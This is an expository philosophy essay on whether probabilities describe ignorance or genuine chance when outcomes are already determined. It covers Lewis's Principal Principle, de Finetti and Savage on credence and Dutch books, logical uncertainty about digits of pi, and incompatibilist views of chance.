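# Epistemic and genuine chance: probability and rational choice when the outcome is already determined

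## Determinism, chance and degrees of belief

Philosophers disagree about what probabilities describe. When someone says a coin has a probability of one half of landing heads, the probability might describe how confident that person is, how far the evidence supports heads, or some physical feature of the coin and the way it flies. Choosing among these interpretations is harder when the outcome is already settled, either because the coin has landed or because the past and the laws of nature allow only one result. People still assign a probability of one half in such cases and bet accordingly.

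### Four bets at even money

Suppose a bookmaker offers four bets, each of which wins or loses the bettor £10. The bettor wins the first if a coin already lying under a cup shows heads. The bettor wins the second if a coin lands heads when the bookmaker tosses it a minute from now, in a world whose laws and past allow only one result. The third bet wins if a radioactive atom decays within its half-life, the time in which it has a probability of one half of decaying. The fourth wins if a particular digit of pi, so far along that nobody has computed it, is even.

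The statistician David Spiegelhalter describes something close to the cup bet in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024). Before a flip, people happily put heads at "50–50". Spiegelhalter then flips the coin, peeks, covers it, and asks for their probability now. Most hesitate before grudgingly repeating the answer. Their hesitation is reasonable, because nothing random remains to happen. Spiegelhalter has seen the coin and would give heads a probability of 1 or 0, so "one half" can only describe the position of someone who has not looked.

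Most of the dispute is about the bet on the toss in the deterministic world. This case is harder because there is no result to peek at yet. But the speed of the thumb, the air in the room and everything else that affects the coin already determine whether it will land heads or tails. Anyone who knew all of this and could do the calculation would know the result, as Spiegelhalter did after he peeked. So perhaps "one half" describes ignorance here too, or perhaps it describes something about coins and tossing that would exist even if nobody were around to be ignorant.

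Uncertainty about when an atom will decay does not seem to come from ignorance. In orthodox quantum theory, two atoms in exactly the same state can decay at different times, and there is no further detail that a better-informed bettor could find out. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* puts radioactive decay among the best candidates for a probability that belongs to the world itself. But Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic theory that makes the same experimental predictions, gives the system a definite prior state for every quality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Chance versus Randomness* point out. If that theory is true, uncertainty about the decay does come from ignorance, as it does with the deterministic toss.

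Arithmetic alone determines whether the digit of pi is even or odd, and it could not have been otherwise. A bettor who knows what pi is already has all the information required, but has not done the computation. A probability of one half still seems sensible. This is somewhat awkward for the usual theory of rational belief, which assigns every logical truth a probability of 1, and whose natural extension does the same for mathematical truths.

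### Determinism and prediction

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. The state of only part of the world may not be enough, because something outside that part can affect what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of a woman who lingers outdoors because a bright star catches her eye. The starlight entered the solar system only the day before, so the state of the whole solar system a month earlier did not fix that she would linger. Similarly, the state of a coin and the thumb flipping it does not fix the result, since a draught or a nudge can arrive from outside.

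For human beings and other finite agents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all". Pierre-Simon Laplace encouraged confusion between the two when he illustrated determinism with a vast intelligence that knows every force and position and is uncertain of nothing. A deterministic system can be unpredictable in practice. On an idealised billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle, the ball follows Newton's laws exactly and has only one possible path. But two shots that start almost alike end up on wildly different paths after a few bounces off the obstacle, so a player with slightly imperfect measurements cannot forecast the shot for long. An indeterministic process can also be predictable on a large scale. If atomic decay is indeterministic, nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay,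 but anyone can predict that very nearly half the atoms in a visible lump of the material will decay in one half-life.

Coin tosses follow the same pattern as the billiard table. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery showed in 2007 that a flipped coin behaves the same way each time if the experimenter controls the starting conditions precisely and keeps out interference. Someone tossing a coin by hand does neither, so an ordinary toss is unpredictable whether or not the world is deterministic.

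### Credence, epistemic probability and chance

A person's credence in a proposition is their degree of belief in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. One traditional way to measure it is by the price of a bet. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell, for 50p, a ticket that pays £1 when the cup coin shows heads, their credence in heads is 0.5. The measure is imperfect because placing a bet can change what the bettor believes or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a large bet on "I will sleep well tonight", which may keep a person awake. It is safer to identify credence with the price a person regards as fair, whether or not they ever trade at it.

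Credence enters decisions through expected utility, which is the value of an option's possible results, each weighted by its probability and added up. For the cup bet the sum is

0.5 × (+£10) + 0.5 × (−£10) = £0,

so the bettor has no reason to take the bet and none to refuse it. If the bookmaker pays £12 on heads and still collects £10 on tails, the sum becomes £6 − £5 = £1, and the bet is worth taking. (Strictly, the weights apply to how much the bettor values the money. Ten pounds means more to a pauper than to a billionaire, but for small stakes the difference rarely matters.) The arithmetic is identical for the toss, the atom and the digit, because all that goes into it is the number.

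Epistemic probability is the credence that a given body of evidence makes reasonable, which may differ from anyone's actual credence. A gambler who has watched five tails in a row may feel 80% sure that the next toss will land heads, while the evidence of an ordinary coin and toss supports 50%. Epistemic probability also differs from objective chance. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that a proposed law of nature may be quite improbable on present evidence although its objective chance of being true is 1. Likewise, a detective's evidence can make it 70% probable that a suspect is guilty, even though the suspect either committed the crime or did not.

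Chance is the objective probability of a single event. In *Chance and Determinism*, Emery takes "objective" to mean that chances do not depend at all on our beliefs or evidence, on the kind of creature we are, or on how we reason. Even the credence a perfectly reasonable person ought to have is therefore not a chance, because it varies with what that person has had the opportunity to learn. Chance also depends on the process that leads to an outcome. A tossed coin and a coin set down heads up may lie on the table in exactly the same way, but only the tossed coin is heads up by chance.

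Nor is chance a frequency. A coin that somebody tosses exactly once and then melts down has a frequency of heads of 0 or 1, however well balanced it was. Every coin with an odd number of tosses would count as biased if its chance of heads were simply its proportion of heads. The mathematics makes the same point. If each toss independently has chance h of heads, the chance of exactly k heads in n tosses is

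[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × hᵏ × (1 − h)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

For ten tosses of a fair coin, this gives a chance of about 25% for five heads and about 1% for nine. If chance and frequency were the same, it would make no sense to say that a fair coin has some chance of landing heads nine times in ten. Frequencies are still excellent evidence about chances, because the likely frequencies cluster more closely around h as n grows.

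### The Principal Principle

If chance and credence are different, they should still be connected, since people use the chance of rain to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The standard account of this connection is in David Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). Lewis bases it on a short questionnaire about a coin that someone will toss at noon.

Suppose you are sure that the chance of heads is 50% and know nothing else relevant. Lewis says your confidence in heads should then be 50%, "of course". Now suppose you also know that the coin has an off-centre weight, that it has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and that duplicates of it land heads about 90% of the time, yet you remain certain that the chance this time is 50%. Lewis's answer is still 50%. He grants that it may be unreasonable to stay certain given this evidence, but thinks this does not matter,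 because we can ask what a person should believe about the toss given their certainty about the chance, even if that certainty is pigheaded.

The general rule that Lewis draws from such cases is the Principal Principle:

C(A | XE) = x.

C is a reasonable initial credence function, which gives the degrees of belief a reasonable person could have before receiving any evidence. A is the proposition in question, here that the coin falls heads at noon. The upright bar means "given". X is the proposition that the chance of A at a particular time t equals x, a number between 0 and 1. E is whatever other evidence the person has, provided that it is compatible with X and admissible at t (admissibility is explained below). XE is the conjunction of X and E. So one's credence in heads, given that the chance of heads is x and given other admissible evidence, should be x.

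The rule governs credence on the supposition that the chance has a certain value. It does not require anyone's credence to match a chance they know nothing about. If the coin is in fact fair but a bettor has good reason to think it loaded, the bettor's credence may reasonably be far from one half.

That makes it useful to people who are unsure of the chance, which is the subject of Lewis's last question. Someone divides their belief among three hypotheses about a coin. They are 27% confident that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. By the Principal Principle their credence in heads, given each hypothesis, should equal the chance on that hypothesis. Weighting each chance by the confidence in it gives

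0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.135 + 0.077 + 0.408 = 0.62.

This person should be 62% confident of heads, although the chance of heads is not 62% on any of the three hypotheses. This credence is their best estimate of the chance, and they should act on it. An even-money bet of £10 on heads, for example, has an expected value of £6.20 − £3.80 = £2.40.

### Admissible evidence

Evidence is admissible when it bears on an outcome only through its bearing on the outcome's chance. Past tosses are Lewis's main example. Suppose the person with the three hypotheses sees one toss land heads, and the chance is the same on every toss. Heads was most likely on the 80% hypothesis, so confidence in that hypothesis rises from 51% to about 66% (0.408 ÷ 0.62), while confidence in the other two falls to about 22% and 12%. With these new weights, the person's credence in heads on the next toss is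 roughly 68%. The observation raised that credence entirely by changing their opinion about the chance. If they had been certain of the chance from the beginning, seeing the toss would not have changed their credence in heads.

Lewis supposes that it is now afternoon, and that a fairly reliable witness reports that the noon toss came up heads. You are as sure as ever that the chance of heads just before noon was 50%, but you should now be close to certain that the coin landed heads. The report is inadmissible because it bears on the outcome directly, rather than through the chance. You should still take it into account, unlike improper testimony that a jury must ignore, because it is better evidence than the chance and overrides it.

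Lewis lists kinds of information that are usually admissible, without defining admissibility. The most important kind is historical. Information about particular facts up to time t is, as a rule, admissible at t, including every detail of the coin and the tosser, however hard to discover. Incompatibilists argue from this broad allowance that there is no chance under determinism. Hypothetical information about how chances depend on history is also usually admissible. Lewis makes an exception for a past that contains seers or time travellers who have witnessed future tosses, and then sets such cases aside.

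### The fixed past

Chances change with time. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and chooses each turn by tossing a coin. At the entrance, the chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42%. After some bad turns it falls to 26% by 11:30, then rises to 78% by 11:45 after luckier ones. The walker reaches the centre at 11:49, and from then on the chance of having reached it by noon is 100%.

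The last step follows from the Principal Principle and the admissibility of history. Let A be a proposition about something that happened before t. A is then part of history, so it is admissible at t and can replace E in the formula, giving C(A | XA) = x. But XA entails A, so this credence is 1, and x is therefore 1. At t, an earlier event has a chance of 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lewis writes, "What's past is no longer chancy", and pictures the world as a tree with a single trunk for the past and many branches for the futures that still have some chance. The argument does not fix the chances that held before the event, so a toss that landed heads at noon may well have had, at a minute to twelve, a chance of one half of landing heads.

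The coin under the cup therefore separates credence from chance even if determinism is false. The bettor knows that the coin's chance of showing heads is now either 1 or 0, but is equally confident of each, so the bettor's credence in heads is still one half (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5). If the toss had a chance of one half before the coin landed, that earlier chance also explains why the even split is the reasonable one. This explanation isn't available for the digit of pi, which never had a chance other than 1 or 0.

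### Where the positions divide

For the toss in the deterministic world, what is in doubt is whether there was ever a chance of one half to begin with. Emery, in *Compatibilism about Chance and Determinism*, asks whether a coin that is already bound to land heads can also, on that very flip, have some chance of landing tails. A chance of this kind, strictly between 0 and 1 for an event that the laws and the past already fix, is a deterministic chance. Compatibilists accept that there can be such chances and incompatibilists deny it. (The same words have a better-known use in the debate about free will, which is a separate matter.)

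Part of the disagreement concerns possibility. If a coin has some chance of landing tails, then presumably it can land tails, but philosophers differ over what to hold fixed in saying so. If we hold fixed the world's microstate, its exact physical condition down to the last particle, a deterministic coin can land only one way. If we hold fixed only a macrostate, a coarser description such as "a person flips a coin in the ordinary manner", the coin can land either way, because that description fits many exact conditions, some leading to heads and some to tails. Eagle (2019), in *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness*, raises a different problem. Determined outcomes seem settled and chancy ones unsettled, so it is hard to see how one outcome could be both determined and chancy. The assumption that the past is fixed can also be challenged. Emery notes that some compatibilist principles allow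 past microscopic events to have chances between 0 and 1, and that on a standard view of time, no fundamental difference between past and future rules this out.

Those who accept deterministic chances still have to explain what in the world makes the chance one half rather than one third, and those who reject them have to explain why tossed coins land heads about half the time if there is no chance of one half to account for it. There is also the factual question of whether the actual world is deterministic and, if it is not, whether the indeterminism of atoms makes any difference to coins and dice. A bettor may think that "one half" describes the atom in one bet and only their own ignorance in another. They must then decide whether this is a reason to prefer one of the bets, and if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature already fix that decision.

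## The view that probability measures only ignorance

Someone betting on the deterministic toss may not need a chance of one half, because a credence of one half is enough to work out what the bet is worth. Several people who helped develop probability theory held this view. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace held that we speak of chance only because we do not know the causes of things. In the twentieth century, the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard J. Savage showed how a person could learn and choose using credences alone, and the physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that people who see randomness in nature are often mistaking their own ignorance for randomness. They disagreed about how tightly evidence constrains a credence, but on all of their views a person could be rational without having any beliefs about chances.

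### Ignorance and knowledge

Laplace (1902), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture of 1795, thought that a single molecule of air follows a path as definite as a planet's, and that we call the planet's path regular and the molecule's haphazard only because we know less about the molecule. He recalls a comet with a very long tail that frightened people across Europe in 1456, who took it for a sign of divine anger. Edmond Halley later recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same object as this one. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its orbit and predicted its return for the spring of 1759, and it came back that year. The comet had followed the same laws all along, and only the astronomers' knowledge had changed.

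Laplace writes that probability is "relative, in part to this ignorance, in part to our knowledge", and illustrates this with three urns, A, B and C. One contains only black balls and the other two contain only white ones. Someone who does not know which is which should give a probability of one third to drawing a black ball from urn C. If they learn that A is white, the probability rises to one half, and if they learn that B is white too, it rises to 1, although the contents of the urns have not changed. Two people with different information can therefore both be right when they give different probabilities for the same urn.

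A believer in chance can accept all of this, since the contents of the urns never changed and were no longer a matter of chance. Laplace needs determinism to extend the lesson to every event, and he derives it from the principle that nothing happens without a cause. Later defenders of the view do not need that premise.

Jaynes used the term "mind projection fallacy" for treating our own uncertainty as a property of the thing we are uncertain about. Calling a coin random merely because we cannot predict it is an example, since better measurements of the toss would remove the randomness without changing the coin. The physicist Bricmont (2019) defends a similar position in *Probabilistic Explanations and the Derivation of Macroscopic Laws*, where he regards a probability as reasoning from the information someone has. If all we know about a coin is that it has two faces and looks symmetrical,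 we should conclude that the probability of heads is one half. A thousand tails in a row would suggest that the coin was not symmetrical, but the reasoning would still have been good. Similarly, if someone argues that Socrates is immortal because he is an angel and angels are immortal, seeing him dead would suggest that one of the premises is false.

Bricmont asks how anyone could tell whether the world is deterministic, without claiming that it is. His example starts with a number between 0 and 1. We write T if the number is at least one half and H if it is less, then double it, drop any whole number in front of the decimal point, and repeat. Starting from 0.7, the numbers run 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, and the letters run T, H, T, T, H. This particular sequence soon repeats itself, but almost every starting number gives one that looks just like the record of a fair coin, even though the rule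 contains no randomness. Someone who saw only the letters could not distinguish this process from one with genuine chances, and would have no reason to bet on the two differently. Irregular results are therefore poor evidence for genuine chances, though such chances may still exist, and a well-supported physical theory might give us a reason to believe in them.

### Betting prices and sure losses

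De Finetti has to explain what limits a person's credences if they do not have to match chances. His answer starts from the betting prices that people use to measure credence. *On rereading Savage (2021)* traces this approach to work by Frank Ramsey (1931) and de Finetti (1937).

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that the coin under the cup shows heads and also a credence of 0.6 that it shows tails. They will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the coin shows heads, and the same for a ticket worth £1 if it shows tails. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets takes £1.20 and pays out £1, so the bettor loses 20p whichever way the coin lies. If both credences were 0.4, the bettor would sell the tickets for 40p each, and the bookmaker would pay 80p for a pair that is certain to bring in £1. Credences are incoherent if they expose someone to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each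 acceptable to the bettor but together guarantee a loss.

A bettor cannot be sold a collection of tickets that loses money in every possible case if each ticket's price equals the bettor's credence and those credences obey the usual rules of probability: none is negative, a certainty gets 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible things is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Under these rules, the expected profit on each ticket, calculated from the bettor's credences, is zero, so the expected profit on any collection of them is also zero. A collection that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected profit, so none can exist.

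The argument works only if the bettor will trade at these prices however many tickets the bookmaker offers. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised edition 1972), Savage objects that this makes sense only if the sums are tiny or each extra pound is worth as much to the bettor as the one before. Savage avoids the problem by deriving a person's credences and the value they place on consequences together, from their choices.

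### Savage's model of choice

In Savage's example, your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelet, and you have volunteered to finish making it. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Omelet of six eggs | No omelet, and five good eggs lost |
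| Break it into a saucer | Omelet of six eggs, and a saucer to wash | Omelet of five eggs, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Omelet of five eggs, and a good egg lost | Omelet of five eggs |

The columns are states, which are descriptions of the world that leave out nothing relevant to the decision. The entries are consequences, meaning anything that may happen to the person. Savage identifies an act with its row, so an act is a rule assigning a consequence to each state. One state is the true one, but the person choosing does not know which. An event is a set of states.

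Savage then states axioms about preferences among acts. The most basic is that preferences form an ordering. Given any two acts, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. If they do not prefer f to g and do not prefer g to h, then they do not prefer f to h.

Savage illustrates what he calls the sure-thing principle with a businessman who would buy a certain property if he knew that the Republicans were going to win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats were. He should therefore buy it without waiting to find out who wins. The formal axiom is that when two acts have the same consequences in some states, a preference between them should depend only on the other states.

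Savage also requires that learning about the world should not change how much a person likes a consequence. Someone choosing between a bathing suit and a tennis racket for a picnic can meet this requirement even though they will change their mind on learning that there is no water nearby. For Savage, the consequences are experiences, such as a swim with friends or sitting on a beach holding a racket while the friends swim, and it is reasonable to rank those the same way wherever the picnic takes place.

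Savage brings in probability through an axiom about prizes. Suppose a man has a brown egg and a white egg, and we offer him a dollar if the one he names turns out to be good. If he names the brown egg, he thinks it more likely to be good than the white one. The axiom requires that he would make the same choice for a penny. The event someone prefers to bet on then depends on their beliefs, not on the size of the prize. A further axiom rules out people who are indifferent between all outcomes.

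To turn "more probable" into numbers, Savage assumes that a person can divide the world into events as improbable as they like, for instance by imagining a long series of coin tosses. Suppose a bettor finds all sixteen possible results of four tosses equally probable. They would rather stake a prize on rain tomorrow than on any nine of the results, but would rather stake it on any ten than on rain. Their credence in rain then lies between 9/16 and 10/16, and more tosses would narrow this range. The method works as long as the bettor has no preference among the sixteen results, whether or not the coin has a one-half chance of landing heads.

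From these axioms, and a technical one for acts with unlimited possible consequences, Savage proves what philosophers call a representation theorem. If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is exactly one probability function P over events, and a utility function U over consequences, such that the person prefers act g to act f exactly when g has the higher expected utility:

EU(f) = P(E₁)U(f₁) + P(E₂)U(f₂) + … + P(Eₙ)U(fₙ),

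where f₁ is the consequence of f if event E₁ occurs, and so on. The only freedom left in U is the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale. As the philosopher Joyce stresses, Savage meant the axioms to be defensible as norms of rationality by someone with no prior commitment to maximising expected utility. The theorem does not imply that anyone does the sum in their head. Savage used it mainly, he says, "to police my own decisions for consistency".

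Neither chance nor the date of the event appears in this construction. Savage writes that the theory "makes no formal reference to time". His examples of what someone might be uncertain about include yesterday's noon temperature in Chicago and the noon temperature there on every day from the year 1 to the year 4000, which covers both past and future. The bets on the coin under the cup, the deterministic toss and the atom therefore all have the same table, with +£10 in one column and −£10 in the other. Suppose a friend offers to tell the bettor whether the next toss is deterministic. If the answer would leave the bettor's credence in heads at one half, it would not change any entry in the table, and no preference that satisfies the axioms could depend on it.

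The axioms may leave out something that matters. Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that an expected utility analysis is merely an argument by analogy, which compares a person's problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and that the analogy is sometimes unconvincing. This is a serious worry about choosing a career, where a person may have no settled preferences for the axioms to organise. It has little force for bets on coins, because they are about as close to a game of chance as a decision can be.

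### De Finetti on unknown chances

People who experiment with coins often say that they are trying to discover an unknown chance. This poses a problem for the view that there are only credences, because people can find out their own credences without tossing a coin. De Finetti showed how to describe what these experimenters are doing without mentioning chance.

A sequence of tosses is exchangeable for someone if their credence in a series of results depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, and not on their order. They would give the same credence to heads, heads, tails as to tails, heads, heads. De Finetti proved that anyone who regards an endless sequence of tosses as exchangeable has exactly the credences of someone who believes that the coin has a fixed but unknown chance p of heads, independent from toss to toss, and who spreads their confidence over the possible values of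 p. In symbols, their credence in any particular series of n tosses with k heads is

∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dM(p),

where M describes the spread and the integral averages over all values of p from 0 to 1. De Finetti did not have to assume M. It follows from the person's credences about the tosses, and it approximates what they expect the proportion of heads to be in a very long run. So when a statistician is unsure of a coin's chance but certain that it is at most one half, Savage can translate this into a claim about credences, which implies among other things that the credence in n heads in a row is at most 1/2ⁿ.

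It is possible to work through an example without using p at all. Suppose that a bettor knows nothing about a bent coin and, for any number of tosses, thinks every possible total of heads equally probable. (This is what statisticians call a uniform prior over the bias.) Ten tosses can produce eleven totals, from no heads to ten, so the bettor's credence in exactly seven heads is 1/11. Seven heads can fall in 120 different orders, which are equally probable because the sequence is exchangeable. The credence in any one of these orders is therefore

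1/11 × 1/120 = 1/1,320.

Now suppose that the bettor sees one of these orders and wants to know how confident to be of heads on the next toss. That would make eight heads in eleven tosses. There are twelve possible totals for eleven tosses, and eight heads can fall in 165 orders, so the credence in the observed series followed by heads is

1/12 × 1/165 = 1/1,980.

Dividing the second credence by the first gives the credence in heads given what has already happened:

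(1/1,980) ÷ (1/1,320) = 8/12, or about 67%.

In general the answer is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. The bettor started at 50% and has learned from experience without ever forming an opinion about a chance. Someone whose M put all its weight on one half would still be at 50% after the same ten tosses, and would regard the seven heads as luck.

Lewis's bettor, who divided their confidence among three possible chances, can be reinterpreted the same way. The division then describes how the bettor expects long sequences to turn out, and the arithmetic is unchanged.

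The theorem holds only if the sequence is infinite, or at least if the bettor would treat it as exchangeable however long it continued. If a hat holds one black ticket and one white, and both are drawn in turn, black then white is as probable as white then black, so the draws are exchangeable. But no spread of confidence over unknown chances fits them, because any spread that gave black some probability would also give some probability to drawing black twice, which is impossible here.

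A believer in chance may also ask why anyone should regard the tosses as exchangeable unless they think the same chance governs them all. A follower of de Finetti can answer that the bettor knows of no reason to expect heads more on one toss than on another, which is a fact about the bettor's knowledge. The two sides need not settle this in order to bet, since they have the same credences and will accept the same bets. But the dispute matters again when someone asks why real coins produce such steady frequencies.

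### Whether credences are too arbitrary

Coherence is a weak requirement. Someone who is 99% confident, for no reason, that the coin under the cup shows heads is safe from Dutch books as long as they are 1% confident of tails. Coherence also does not determine how to repair credences that conflict. Savage imagines a person who finds all 32 results of five tosses equally probable but also thinks that four or more heads in five tosses is more probable than heads on both of the first two. If the 32 results are equally probable, these probabilities are 6/32 and 8/32, so the person has to give up one of the two judgements, but it could be either. Rational choice may therefore seem to have no basis if it depends on credences that only have to be coherent.

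Savage replies that shared evidence tends to bring people's credences closer together. For example, three bettors watch the same bent coin. The first has the uniform prior described above. The second suspects that the coin favors tails, as strongly as the first would after seeing one head in ten tosses. The third is far more stubborn, and starts where the first would be after seeing 1,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. The table gives each bettor's credence that the next toss will land heads.

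| Evidence they all see | Uniform | Suspicious | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 17% | 10% |
| 7 heads in 10 tosses | 67% | 41% | 10% |
| 700 heads in 1,000 tosses | 70% | 69% | 15% |

By the end, the first two bettors would accept almost exactly the same bets, even though they began far apart. Savage proves more generally that if the observations are independent given each hypothesis, and the hypotheses assign them different probabilities, then a person who initially gives the true hypothesis some credence can be almost certain of ending up highly confident of it.

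The stubborn bettor would also come to agree, but only after far more than a thousand tosses. Savage concedes that however many observations we plan in advance, they will fail to reconcile some opinions that are not extreme in any precise sense. Someone who starts with a credence of zero in a hypothesis will never come to believe it, whatever the evidence. Convergence also doesn't help someone who has to bet tonight on a single coin under a cup.

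Jaynes and Bricmont would reject arbitrary credences from the start. They hold that people with the same information should have the same credences, and they find these by maximising entropy, a measure of how noncommittal a set of probabilities is:

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ).

For a coin, probabilities of one half each give an entropy S of 0.69, while 90% and 10% give only 0.33. Someone who knows nothing that favours either side should therefore choose one half, because choosing any other number, as the 99% believer does, means claiming information they don't have.

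The trouble is that the probability can depend on how we list the possibilities. Savage describes an urn that contains two white balls, two black balls, or one of each. If we treat these three cases as equally probable, the probability of one of each is 1/3. If we instead consider the balls one at a time, each equally likely to be white or black, there are four equally probable cases. Two of them have one ball of each colour, so the probability is 1/2. Someone who knows only what Savage tells us has no obvious reason to prefer either list.

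The objection is partly right. Where evidence is thin and there is no natural way to divide up the possibilities, two reasonable people can have different credences, and Savage's theory doesn't settle which of them should bet. But nearly everyone agrees about ordinary coins and dice, because we have long experience with such devices and because almost any smooth distribution of credence over how fast a wheel or coin will spin leads to nearly the same credences about the outcome. Believing in chance doesn't obviously help in the hard cases, since someone who doesn't know a chance still needs a credence about what it is.

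### The digit of pi

The bet on an uncomputed digit of pi ought to be the best case for this view, since there was never a chance of one half for the bettor's credence to match. Yuan (2016) observes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that if someone asks you for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, you will probably assign each possible digit a probability of about 1/10.

Savage's model does not permit this. A state is a way the world might be, and pi has the same digits in every state. "The digit is even" must therefore have a probability of 1 if the digit is even and 0 if it is odd. Savage includes the decimal expansion of pi among his examples of uncertainty, but admits that it is anomalous, because a person could work it out by logic alone. He accepts that the rational person of his theory cannot be uncertain about any mathematical question that a proof could decide, and could give the ten-thousandth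 digit on demand. He doubted that a truly formal theory of mathematical uncertainty was possible, though he thought de Finetti was more hopeful.

Dutch books raise the same difficulty. Suppose that the digit is even, and that a bettor sells for 50p a ticket that pays £1 if the digit is even. The bettor is bound to lose 50p, whatever the rest of the world is like, and so is incoherent by the usual definition. But the buyer may not know that they are bound to win.

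In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed solving this problem by counting as possible whatever a person has not yet ruled out, even if a perfect logician could rule it out at once. A guaranteed loss is then a sign of irrationality only if the bettor loses in every case they have not ruled out. For someone who has not computed the digit, all ten values remain possible, so a credence of one half in "even" is coherent. Computing it eliminates nine of them, much as lifting the cup eliminates tails. Someone checking a logical formula line by line can likewise become more confident of it as each line comes out true, rather than having to be certain from the start. Later philosophers have extended Hacking's idea from Dutch books to arguments that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate.

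Hacking's proposal makes coherence easier to achieve, but this has a drawback. A bettor who has failed to notice that heads and tails exclude each other is no longer incoherent for giving each a credence of 0.6. The proposal also leaves open how someone should revise their credences while they are still thinking and have done only some of the necessary mathematics.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley has worked on that second problem. In slides on *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate it with a ten-sided die and the square root of ten. After a minute's thought, your credence that the die will land on 7 should be 10%, and it should stay there however long you think, because you have no more information to think about. Your credence that the tenth digit of √10 is 7 should also start at 10%, but it might fall to 1% after a day's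 work and should reach 0% with unlimited time. A snapshot of the die is an intermediate case. Thinking about the picture might raise your credence from 10% to 15%, and to at most 16% with unlimited time, since the picture doesn't show everything that affects the roll. Someone looking at a deterministic coin in mid-air is in much the same position, because they lack both information and the time to use it.

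The paper gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal mathematical language and keeps revising these probabilities. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), compares the algorithm to a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and a probability of 50% means that the algorithm will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Roughly, the requirement is that no trader who uses a reasonably fast method and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from these prices over time. A method is reasonably fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. This requirement replaces the old rule against Dutch books, which no reasoner with limited time could obey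 in mathematics.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their algorithm meets this requirement, and that several other good properties follow from it. The algorithm learns to predict patterns among mathematical truths, often long before it could check each one. If no reasonably fast method can find a pattern in a series of statements, it learns to give each statement a probability close to the overall frequency of true ones. Suppose half the digits of pi are even, and no such method can predict distant digits better than guessing. The algorithm's probability that a distant digit is even will then settle near one half until it has had time to compute that digit. It also learns to estimate its own current probabilities accurately, while avoiding the paradoxes that usually arise when statements refer to themselves.

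This answers Savage's doubt by showing that a formal theory can accommodate uncertainty about mathematics, but it is less useful as advice to a gambler. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), describes the algorithm as "computable (though inefficient)", and the algorithm's guarantees concern its behaviour over unlimited time. A trader may make a lot of money from its early mistakes, as long as the profits do not grow forever. Someone betting this evening on whether a single digit is even has to rely on the fact that half of the digits from 0 to 9 are even and that nothing they know favours one digit over another.

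## The view that genuine chance requires indeterminism

De Finetti thought a gambler could do without the concept of chance, but incompatibilists keep it and hold that genuine chance requires indeterminism. They think a radioactive atom may really have a chance of one half of decaying, but that a coin in a deterministic world never had any chance of landing other than the way it did. The philosophers Karl Popper and David Lewis treated this view as close to obvious, and Jonathan Schaffer later argued for it in detail.

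### Popper and Lewis

Popper wrote that "objective physical probabilities are incompatible with determinism" (quoted in Loewer's 2001 paper *Determinism and Chance*). He thought this explained why so many physicists who believed in determinism treated probability as subjective, the only reasonable view open to them. In Popper's own theory, a chance is a propensity, the strength of a situation's tendency to produce a certain result. Loewer points out that this theory rules out deterministic chance. If a law guarantees that a particular coin toss produces heads, the toss's tendency to produce heads is as strong as it can be, so the chance is 1.

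Popper also argued from chance to indeterminism. Statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of heat and gases by assigning probabilities to the arrangements of their particles, and Popper took its success to show that the laws governing gases are indeterministic. Loewer replies that deterministic laws, given suitable starting conditions, would have produced all the spreading gases and melting ice that anyone has seen. Handfield and Wilson (2014), in *Chance and Context*, share Popper's premise that if talk of chance were useful only where the underlying physics was indeterministic, its usefulness in casinos and laboratories would be compelling evidence for indeterminism. They think it is obviously no such evidence, so they reject incompatibilism. An incompatibilist can avoid both conclusions by denying that the useful probabilities in casinos and gas theory are chances.

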